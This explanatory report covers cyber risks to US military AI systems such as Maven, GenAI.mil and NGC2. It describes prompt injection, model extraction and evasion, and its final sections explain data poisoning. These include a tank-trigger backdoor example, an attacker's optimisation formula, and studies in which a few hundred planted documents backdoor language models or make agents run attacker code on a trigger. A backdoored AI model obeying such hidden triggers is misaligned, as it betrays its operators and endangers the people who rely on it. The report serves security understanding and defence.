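# Cyber vulnerabilities of AI systems in military networks and espionage against them

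## Military AI systems and what an intruder could want from them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in sensor data, advise commanders, and read and write documents. Much of this software runs inside the networks that carry intelligence reports, orders and targeting data. Intruders have attacked those networks for decades by stealing passwords and exploiting programming errors. AI enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an intruder can put something into a system or take something out. Intruders can now also target the data used to train the software, the finished model, or the images and text that the model processes in use.

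A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers on the training data. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs. An intruder who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave on every input, and many published attacks depend on this.

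Most of the public evidence concerns the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel among the other states that are adopting AI to guide military work from logistics to cyber operations. In recent American documents, the phrase "Super Intelligence" covers the same technologies as "AI". The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

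### Three kinds of military AI

Recognition models pick objects out of sensor data. The US Navy's Project AMMO builds them for underwater drones that hunt for mines. The drones carry cameras and side-scan sonar, which draws a picture of the seabed from echoes, and the model marks shapes that may be explosives. In April 2026, while Iranian mines threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab up to $99.7 million to expand the project, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026).

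A decision-support system combines many data sources to advise commanders, for example on targets or logistics. The main American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of a 2017 programme for labelling drone imagery, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), and still includes recognition software. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. It draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, then proposes a weapon for each target. Palantir maintains that people select and approve the targets.

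Maven spread quickly during the 2026 war with Iran. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), and another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands on 1 October. Maven now also handles supply, readiness and budget data, and has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). An intruder who gained access to Maven could therefore find in one place material that used to be spread across several.

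The third kind is the general language model, the technology behind commercial chatbots. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to such models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. By late September, an official claimed that the portal had had more than two million users in one week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The portal is only for unclassified work, but its cloud standard, Impact Level 5, permits sensitive unclassified information. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) cites a former official who said that the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) help test models before release.

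Some of these models work as agents, meaning they can use tools, for example to search files, send messages or run code. Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026) that Stanley counted more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil by July. The number probably overstates what they can do. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official complained of being unable to build agents on the portal, connect other programs to it or give it access to an email inbox. Many of the 100,000 may be chatbots with saved instructions. The difference matters for security because an intruder who misleads a real agent may get it to act, rather than just give a bad answer.

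Commercial models have also reached classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified data (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) added Oracle to the list. Maven already used such models, including Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and replaced its models. A senior official told Vincent that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers by September, and that all of the Maven work had moved months earlier.

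In early May 2026, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, sent an internal email announcing a joint task force to assess how commercial models can run safely on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification. The public account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Politico, and The Decoder summarised Politico's story in *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The account describes an assessment and names no model that the task force had installed. The task force's progress as of December 2026 is not public.

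### The life of a model

Project AMMO is unusually well documented for a military model, and a surprising number of organisations handle what ends up on the drone.

The Navy's AI pipeline for finding mines starts with drones that scan the seabed. Crews bring the recordings back, and people label which shapes are mines and which are rocks or wreckage. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, set up the pipeline with the customer, a Navy program office called PMS 408. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) named the five companies involved: Domino, Latent AI, Fiddler AI, Weights & Biases and Arize AI.

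Developers then train the model on the labelled data and compare versions. Part of this happens on rented infrastructure. Fiddler AI's monitoring software runs in AWS GovCloud, a section of Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to the company's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*. Training on classified data needs secure government computing instead. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes a pipeline step that converts the finished model to fit the drone's small processor.

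Delivered software needs an "authority to operate" before it may run on a Pentagon network, and approval can take up to 18 months. The services want to speed this up. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reported that the Army opened a platform in October 2026 that scans a supplier's code in an isolated environment and cuts evaluation from months to minutes. Such scans look for flaws in code, so they cannot verify what a model has learned, which is stored in its weights.

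For AMMO, the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific took the prototype into production. Latent AI advertises over-the-air updates, which would let the vehicles receive new versions of the model without a technician at the dockside. The model then runs on the drone underwater, and sailors review the results after the mission. When the model performs poorly, the monitoring software flags the errors, developers retrain the model, and the process repeats.

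That last loop used to take up to six months and now takes days, according to Domino. Fiddler puts the reduction at 97%. Both companies have a product to sell, and the Navy had no immediate comment on Domino's figure. If these figures are roughly right, when an enemy learns to fool a model, the Navy can repair it within the same week. But an intruder in the pipeline also gets a new delivery to tamper with every few days, and reviewers have less time to notice the tampering.

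A company trains a commercial language model on enormous collections of text before any armed force receives it, and the military customer mostly does not see this process. Engineers often use retrieval to make the model useful on military questions without further training. The system fetches stored documents when a user enters a query and gives them to the model to read. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* described this as a way to let a model use sensitive files without absorbing them, with each analyst able to fetch only what the job allows. Retrieval keeps the secrets out of the model's weights, but their safety then depends on the document store and its access controls.

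### Networks and air gaps

The US military keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy. The unclassified one carries everyday email and administration and reaches the internet through monitored gateways. The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, carries secret information, whose disclosure could seriously damage national security. Top-secret networks carry information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage, including much of what the intelligence agencies collect. Maven runs at all three levels. Terrill noted that the Marine Corps could reach it only on SIPRNet until October 2026. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) cites a person familiar with the expansion who said Marines would now get all three versions.

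An air gap is the absence of any connection between a network and less trusted ones. It prevents someone on the internet from querying a model inside the network or downloading its weights. Few military networks can be completely isolated, though, because they need sensor feeds, software updates and new models from outside. These arrive on physical media or through gateways that inspect each file. In 2008 an infected flash drive carried malware onto classified American networks, as William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later.

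AI makes transfers into an isolated network harder to police. A gateway can check that an image file is valid and carries no known malware, but not whether the tank in the image is a decoy. Isolation also does not remove hidden behaviour from a model that arrived with it, or stop an employee who already has an account. It protects better against theft than against corruption, because a thief also has to get something out, while a saboteur may need only to get something in.

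### What the intruder is after

*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) sorted attacks by whether they harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The intruder wants to steal information, corrupt results or deny service. Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three categories in a primer for policymakers.

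An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights from a server or by model extraction, which means building a copy from the model's answers to many queries. Often the training data, the documents the model retrieves, or the questions staff ask it are more valuable to an attacker than the model itself. A model can even produce secrets that no file contains. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, an executive at a security vendor, describes a hypothetical case in which someone gives an AI system maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment data, each properly protected, and then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is a list of weak points. Lee's company sells protection against such leaks, but his reasoning is sound, and a spy with one stolen account could ask the same question.

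One form of corruption is data poisoning, which means planting or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a word or a patch in an image, is present. Evasion changes an input, rather than the model, so that the model misreads it. Saltini's example is drone imagery altered to conceal a mobile missile launcher. The usual method against language models is prompt injection, which places text where the model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Saltini called attacks on integrity the most prevalent kind, but gave no count of incidents.

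Denial of service is the goal least specific to AI, since flooding a server or encrypting its disks works on any software. But AI makes an outage more harmful. Tom's Hardware reports that Maven lets about 20 people match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. An army that has given up the larger staff cannot quickly bring it back. Corrupting a system may also take it out of use if commanders find out and switch it off.

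Which of these an attacker can attempt depends on access.

| Access | Military example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only the physical scene | Covering or repainting a vehicle that a drone will film | Evasion |
| Queries | Using a stolen account on a chatbot or decision-support system | Model extraction; questions that draw out secrets |
| Data | Publishing images or text that a model will later learn from or read | Data poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection |
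| A place inside the network | Controlling the server that holds the model | Copying weights, altering the model or its inputs, shutting it down |
| An insider | Recruiting an employee of the armed force or a supplier | Any of the above, within that person's permissions |

An enemy who paints a vehicle or plants a document can attack a military AI system without breaking into its network, because the armed force itself brings the image or document inside. MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* reported that Nick Polk, a White House cybersecurity official, said in May 2026 that an attacker first has to "get into the network". His advice is sound for ordinary hacking but does not cover these attacks.

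The attacker's access also matters when interpreting any laboratory result. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants. A 90% rate achieved with a full copy of the model's weights is weak evidence of what an enemy could do by only arranging objects in a field. Researchers score detectors differently, using ROC-AUC, where 1.0 means perfect separation of good from bad and 0.5 means guessing. Tests by red teams, people who attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, are closer to real conditions.

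This section treats AI as a target, but attackers can also use AI as a tool to break into military networks. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, commander of the US Air Force's cyber arm, said in August 2026 that AI agents now cut the time for reconnaissance and writing attack code from months or years to minutes and seconds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. Hensley was arguing for faster defences and gave no measurements. If his claim is even partly right, more attackers can reach the servers that hold military models.

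Defenders are responding with their own AI agents, which also become targets. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command is building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, called an "agent workforce" to run, defend and attack networks. An intruder who hijacked one of these agents could use any access the Army had given it. Eubank said in October that a human still checks all of the agents' work, and that the command will let them do more alone as they prove reliable.

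## How connections to other military systems open ways in

A model on a military network depends on other systems to collect its data, store its files, pass on its answers and control who may use it. Most of these systems run ordinary software with the usual flaws, so an intruder who cannot get into the model directly may still get into one of them.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the clearest public example of these connections. It replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one pool of data, according to DVIDS's *Army leaders*, a July 2026 Army announcement. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, divides NGC2 into four layers. The transport layer consists of the radios and satellite links that move information. The infrastructure layer supplies computers and storage. The data layer holds the shared information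 and the AI services that work on it, and the application layer contains the programs soldiers see on their screens.

### What an intruder gains at each connection

Data feeds bring in images, radar tracks, position reports and messages. Another program usually prepares this data before a model receives it, for example by shrinking an image or putting numbers on a common scale. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, warn that an attacker can target this step. Changing the scale skews every number the model reads, and a compromised software library can add noise to images or cut off text, even though the sensor and the model both work as designed. An intruder can also delay a feed, so that the model receives a tank's position from 20 minutes ago when the tank may have since moved.

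An AI system's storage holds recordings, documents for retrieval, earlier outputs and the file of weights. Spying on it requires only permission to read these files, while sabotage requires permission to write to them. Altering a stored file has a more lasting effect than altering a data feed, because the file stays altered until someone notices and every program that opens it picks up the change.

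The server that runs the model handles its inputs, weights and answers, so whoever controls it can copy the weights, read the questions staff ask, or replace the answers before staff see them, all without understanding the model. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also describe less obvious aims, such as slowing the system down or flooding its users with false alarms until they stop trusting it. They also cite a 2021 attack that relied on physical access, called Hermes, in which researchers extracted entire models by reading the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics processor. That would be hard to do in a guarded data centre, but the Army wants NGC2 computers that fit in vehicles and that soldiers can carry on foot, and an enemy can capture those.

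User accounts carry queries, orders and approvals. A thief with a stolen password can see whatever the account's owner can, which may be a great deal in a combined data pool. Security measures also have to be usable in combat. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that an early version of NGC2's tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers change it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. The change was sensible, but it also helps anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet, so security now depends heavily on the background checks.

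According to Axios, NGC2 combines more than 40 third-party applications from over 60 suppliers. Each application has to read some of the shared data, and some have to change it. An intruder who exploits a flaw in one of them gains its permissions. The suppliers also build on code from elsewhere. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public library of Python software, using the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The standard installation tool gave priority to the public library, so developers who installed a test version of PyTorch got the attacker's package, which collected and sent out usernames, network addresses and personal files.

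Links to other commands carry shared pictures of the battlefield, requests and intelligence. Stanton, the general in charge of defending the US military network, told the Senate in 2025 that 45 organisations own a portion of it. In May 2026 the 25th Infantry Division connected sensors, artillery and airspace management from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines at the same time, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Army testers recorded data exchange with multinational partners early that year. An intruder can look for the least careful organisation among those connected, break in there, and then send data to the others as a trusted partner.

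The links to weapons carry target coordinates and fire missions. During a 2025 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions with the new software, according to Anduril, which leads the NGC2 prototype. An intruder could misuse this link by inserting wrong coordinates further up the chain, without controlling a gun. The Army values NGC2 partly because it shortens the time between finding a target and firing on it, but this also leaves less time to notice wrong coordinates.

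### Why the surrounding software is often the easier target

The best-known attacks on AI in the research literature are mathematical. To make a model misclassify a photograph, the attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. In one famous case, people still saw a school bus in the altered photograph, but the model classified it as an ostrich. The calculation requires a full copy of the model's weights. Without one, the attacker has to send the model many queries and estimate its behaviour from the answers.

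An intruder who already controls the server can skip all of this and change the word "bus" to "ostrich" in the output. Smith and Ingram conclude that attacks on the software around a model are often more practical than mathematical ones, and add that published mathematical attacks may fail in real conditions. They base their case partly on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. The gradients in the title are the results of the pixel calculation.

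The conclusion holds only if the attacker already has access to the network. Getting that access may be most of the work of attacking an isolated military network, whereas an enemy who uses paint to fool an AI system needs no network access. Smith and Ingram's survey collects published cases and their own experience, and does not measure how often either kind of attack succeeds. Their claim is therefore strongest for insiders, suppliers and intruders who have already broken in by some other means.

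Smith and Ingram give civilian examples of weak points in common AI tools. Pickle, a common file format for models, can run hidden commands when a program opens the file. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and others were still turning up there a year later. The developers of Keras, an AI framework, added a safe mode against a similar problem. But to stay compatible with older versions, Keras still opened their files under the old rules, so an attacker could bypass the protection by supplying an old-style file. Smith and Ingram say progress has been slow because the AI community mostly prioritizes getting models to perform well. They do not report that anyone has used these flaws against a military system, but military developers who use the same frameworks inherit the same problems.

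### How one fault spreads

In a hypothetical brigade, a supply-planning application only needs to read vehicles' recorded positions, but the technician who installed it also gave it permission to change them. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the application to take over its permissions can then do both.

An intruder who can alter position reports can make an AI model elsewhere on the network misidentify friendly vehicles, without changing the model's weights or the video it analyses. For example, a model might compare drone video with position reports to tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones. If the intruder shifts a friendly convoy's reported position three kilometres to the east, the model detects the convoy's eight trucks on a road, finds no friendly report within 200 metres, and labels them "probably hostile", as it was designed to do.

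Two other systems rely on that label. A fire-planning application adds the trucks to its list of possible targets, and a route planner marks the road as enemy-held and sends other units around it, including soldiers who might have recognised the trucks. An officer who has doubts about the target and checks the route map will see the road marked as enemy-held, but this isn't independent confirmation because both programs copied the same label.

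Removing the supply application's permission to change positions would have prevented the intruder from feeding false ones to the model. The intruder could still have read where every vehicle was, which would be serious espionage. The other usual safeguards would have been less reliable. A code scan might have missed the flaw, and a log of the application's activity would mostly have helped investigators afterwards. The brigade did have a human check, but both of the officer's screens showed data from the same source.

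### The NGC2 memo and its aftermath

The first NGC2 prototype had far wider permissions than the invented supply application. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $100 million contract to build it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Eight weeks later, Anduril was field-testing a working version. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, obtained the memo, and Reuters also saw it. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) gives the fullest account.

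Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or duties, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had never assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more, still under review, each had over 200 flaws to assess.

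These two counts measure different things, because the 25 flaws had already been rated for severity and the 600 or more in the other three applications had not yet been rated. Reviewers often find that many such unrated entries are harmless or duplicates. The published findings describe weaknesses in accounts, records and code rather than in an AI model, but the model would have inherited all of them.

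The three problems made each other worse. An intruder could get in through a flaw in an unassessed application and use a single account to reach everything, with no log of the intrusion. Chiulli therefore warned of "persistent undetectable access" by an adversary and told the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes another passage in which Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

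Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir maintained that the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. This does not necessarily contradict Chiulli, who was judging the combined system and the applications it hosted. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Reuters in a written statement that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. In an interview on 3 October, he said that the suppliers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

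The headline of a trade article, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), made the Army's response sound more final than it was. In the article, Garciga described only "triaging" vulnerabilities and putting mitigations in place. There is no public evidence that an intruder ever used the flaws, but the system kept no record of its users' activity, so it could not have supplied much evidence either way.

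That October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said the service was introducing attribute-based access control, according to GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. This method compares a user's clearance, unit and task with labels on the data before granting access. Someone has to label the data first, and Rey described this as a problem the Army was still working on.

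By July 2026, officials were describing much stricter controls to reporters invited to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. Every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the system, and security teams kept scanning it afterwards. The Army had turned away suppliers that could not meet its requirements. During recent testing, monitoring tools had detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. The episode suggests that the Army had closed at least part of the gap in monitoring, because the tools could not have flagged the behaviour if nothing had recorded it.

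Almost everything the public knows about the repairs comes from the Army or its suppliers, and nobody has published new figures to compare with the 25 and the 600. The Army says that in May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division fought through cyber and electronic attacks based on real threats, but its announcement does not give the results. GAO found that an Army evaluation of tests in January and February 2026 still listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a subject for future events. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, has no separate entry for NGC2.

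The Army is extending NGC2 to more units. In June 2026 it chose a common data layer for both test divisions, with Anduril in the lead and Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported in September that III Armored Corps was the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under the Army's new fielding process. The tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, though Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, notes that the pace depends on money. A flaw in the common data layer affects every unit that uses it until the Army repairs it, but a single repair can fix it for all of them.

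### A tenfold rise in vulnerabilities

Much of what the new NGC2 connects to is old. On 10 September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence and directs the Defense Information Systems Agency, told a conference in Washington that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, to its "potential peril". Lawrence (2026) reports in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* that Stanton contrasted this with how the services keep tanks, aircraft and ships ready. According to MeriTalk, his example of neglected upkeep was upgrading an operating system when a newer version comes out.

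Stanton also said that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix ready, had grown tenfold. These are flaws in ordinary software, including the operating systems and servers on which military AI now depends, rather than in AI models. He gave no starting number, period or particular network, so the figure is not a count of flaws in Pentagon systems.

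Many of the flaws behind the tenfold rise had probably existed for years before AI tools made them easy to find. In The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026), Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also said that AI lets companies find ten times more vulnerabilities, and she thinks this helps defenders more than attackers. That may be true of a company that installs its fixes promptly, but an organisation thirty years behind on maintenance benefits much less, and its enemies can read the same published list of flaws.

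Stanton also said that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but that AI now helps attackers combine several minor ones into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal usernames, a second might allow unlimited password guesses, and a third might let an ordinary user act as an administrator. A reviewer who looked at each flaw separately could reasonably postpone fixing all three.

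The Pentagon formally postpones such repairs through a "plan of action and milestones", which records a known flaw and a promise to deal with it later. According to Executive Gov, Stanton wants the military to treat these entries as deferred maintenance, with commanders accountable for the risk. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Statement for the Record* from March 2026 describes another remedy, which is to replace the Pentagon agencies' separate networks with one standard environment that defenders can learn thoroughly. Any flaw in the standard would then be present everywhere, as with NGC2's common data layer.

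### The cost of hurried patching

Patching faster can also disrupt networks. On 17 November 2026 the NSA's classified internal network, NSANet, went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said technicians had installed a patch for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and some systems had not restarted as expected. The agency first staggered staff arrivals and then, that night, let only essential personnel onto its campus, according to CNN reporting relayed in the Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*. The NSA called the event scheduled maintenance and said its critical work continued.

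Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a source who told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the network was working on Wednesday. Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026) cites an NBC News report, based on two people with knowledge of the matter, that it was still down on Thursday. Officials saw no sign of a cyberattack. AI tools had helped researchers exploit the PHP flaws, but The Record could not establish whether AI or a person had discovered the flaw that led to the patch.

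Several large organisations had outages that week, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no link between the outages. The NSA case is the clearest example of a security patch taking down a military network. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. A military AI system runs on those components, so it stops when they do, and the staff who relied on it must work without it.

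Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck recommends that defenders first patch the vulnerabilities attackers are known to have used, so that they can test the other patches properly. By mid-November, the public record for 2026 had reached about 100,000 vulnerabilities, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. His advice is good against criminals, who mostly reuse methods that already work. It is less reassuring for an armed force, because a foreign intelligence service tries to keep its methods off any list of known attacks, and because Stanton's chains consist of the flaws that Bressers would leave for later.

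NSANet has no connection to the internet, so an outsider could not have reached a PHP flaw there directly. The flaw would mainly have helped someone already inside. A few more days of testing would probably have carried less risk there than on a public website, though three decades of deferred maintenance may well have begun with equally reasonable-sounding decisions. Stanton has suggested using digital twins, working copies of a network, to predict the effects of an AI agent's changes before it makes them. Technicians could use the same copies to test whether a patched server restarts, but the flaw would stay open on the real network during the tests.

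## Corrupting the data a model learns from

An attacker who slips false examples into a model's training data can change the model's behavior without exploiting a flaw in the server that runs it. Ordinary security patches do not undo the change.

Suppose an armed force trains a model to recognise vehicles in drone pictures. The training data contains 100,000 pictures, each with a label such as "tank" or "truck". An attacker adds 300 pictures of tanks with an orange panel on the roof, each labelled "truck".

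Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on these labels. The planted pictures conflict with the genuine ones, and linking the orange panel with the answer "truck" is the easiest way to reduce the error on both. The genuine pictures don't weaken this link because none of them contains such a panel.

The developers then test the model on pictures they kept out of training. None of these has an orange panel, so the model scores as well as a clean one and the armed force accepts it. During a war, the enemy bolts orange panels to its tanks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists this type of backdoor, in which a sensor picks up a physical trigger from the real scene.

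### The attacker's problem as a formula

The attacker cannot set the model's weights, only choose examples and leave the rest to the victim's training. Two surveys, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In simplified notation, the attacker must

choose P, with |P| ≤ m, to minimise A(θ\*(P)),

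where θ\*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

- D is the genuine training data, which the attacker cannot change.
- P is the set of planted examples, |P| is the number of them, and m is the most the attacker can get in.
- D ∪ P is both sets together, which is what the victim trains on.
- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights.
- L is the training loss, a number that measures how badly a model with weights θ does on the data.
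- θ\*(P) is the finished model's weights. They depend on P because the planted examples took part in training.
- A is the attacker's own score for the finished model. It is lower the closer the model comes to behaving as the attacker wants.

In the tank example, A could be the sum of how often the model still recognises a tank under an orange panel and how much worse than a clean model it does on ordinary pictures. Solving the problem exactly would take a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to train a new model for every choice of P. Researchers have found shortcuts, such as back-gradient descent, which estimates the effect of changing P without solving the whole training problem each time. Attackers can also skip the optimisation and write the examples by hand, as researchers did in the experiments below.

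An attacker who only wants to lower the model's general accuracy uses a different A, one that improves as the model makes more mistakes of any kind. ExecutiveGov cites a finding that poisoning 3% of a training set cut accuracy by 11%, but doesn't describe the model or the task. Each planted example may look ordinary, but developers with clean test data will notice a drop of that size and can refuse the model. If they do, the attacker has caused delay and expense. A backdoor doesn't lower ordinary accuracy, so it suits an attacker preparing for a war that may be years away.

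### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, which for a large language model would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research.

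The researchers chose a harmless backdoor that was easy to measure, in which the model would write gibberish after the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and spread 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with different amounts of clean text.

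The researchers tested the attack by giving each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity (unpredictability) of its continuations. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

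The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the average planted document had 1,680 tokens, so the share works out as follows:

- clean text: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- planted text: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about as well, probably because the trigger never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples.

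The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers adapt a finished model with a smaller set of examples. They planted examples that made the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. This result may matter more to armed forces than the main one, because they are more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch.

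The study that used 250 documents to put a backdoor into language models tested models of up to 13 billion weights, well below the largest commercial models. It therefore does not support ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size". The researchers also tested the gibberish backdoor before the later training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and those stages might have removed it. Anthropic itself wrote that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

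### Follow-up work in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to train a much more harmful behaviour into models, which was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker when the trigger appeared. They used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and poisoned the data only in the first stage of training. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

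The attack failed in all five runs with 250 planted documents. When about half a million poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model obeyed the trigger at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The success rate on a single attempt was 50.9%, which is more than enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent every day.

The failure at 250 documents can't be compared directly with the earlier study, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens. About 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the original 250. In one run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. Training a model to take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more poisoned text than training it to produce gibberish, but one run per setting on small models is too little to establish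 a reliable threshold.

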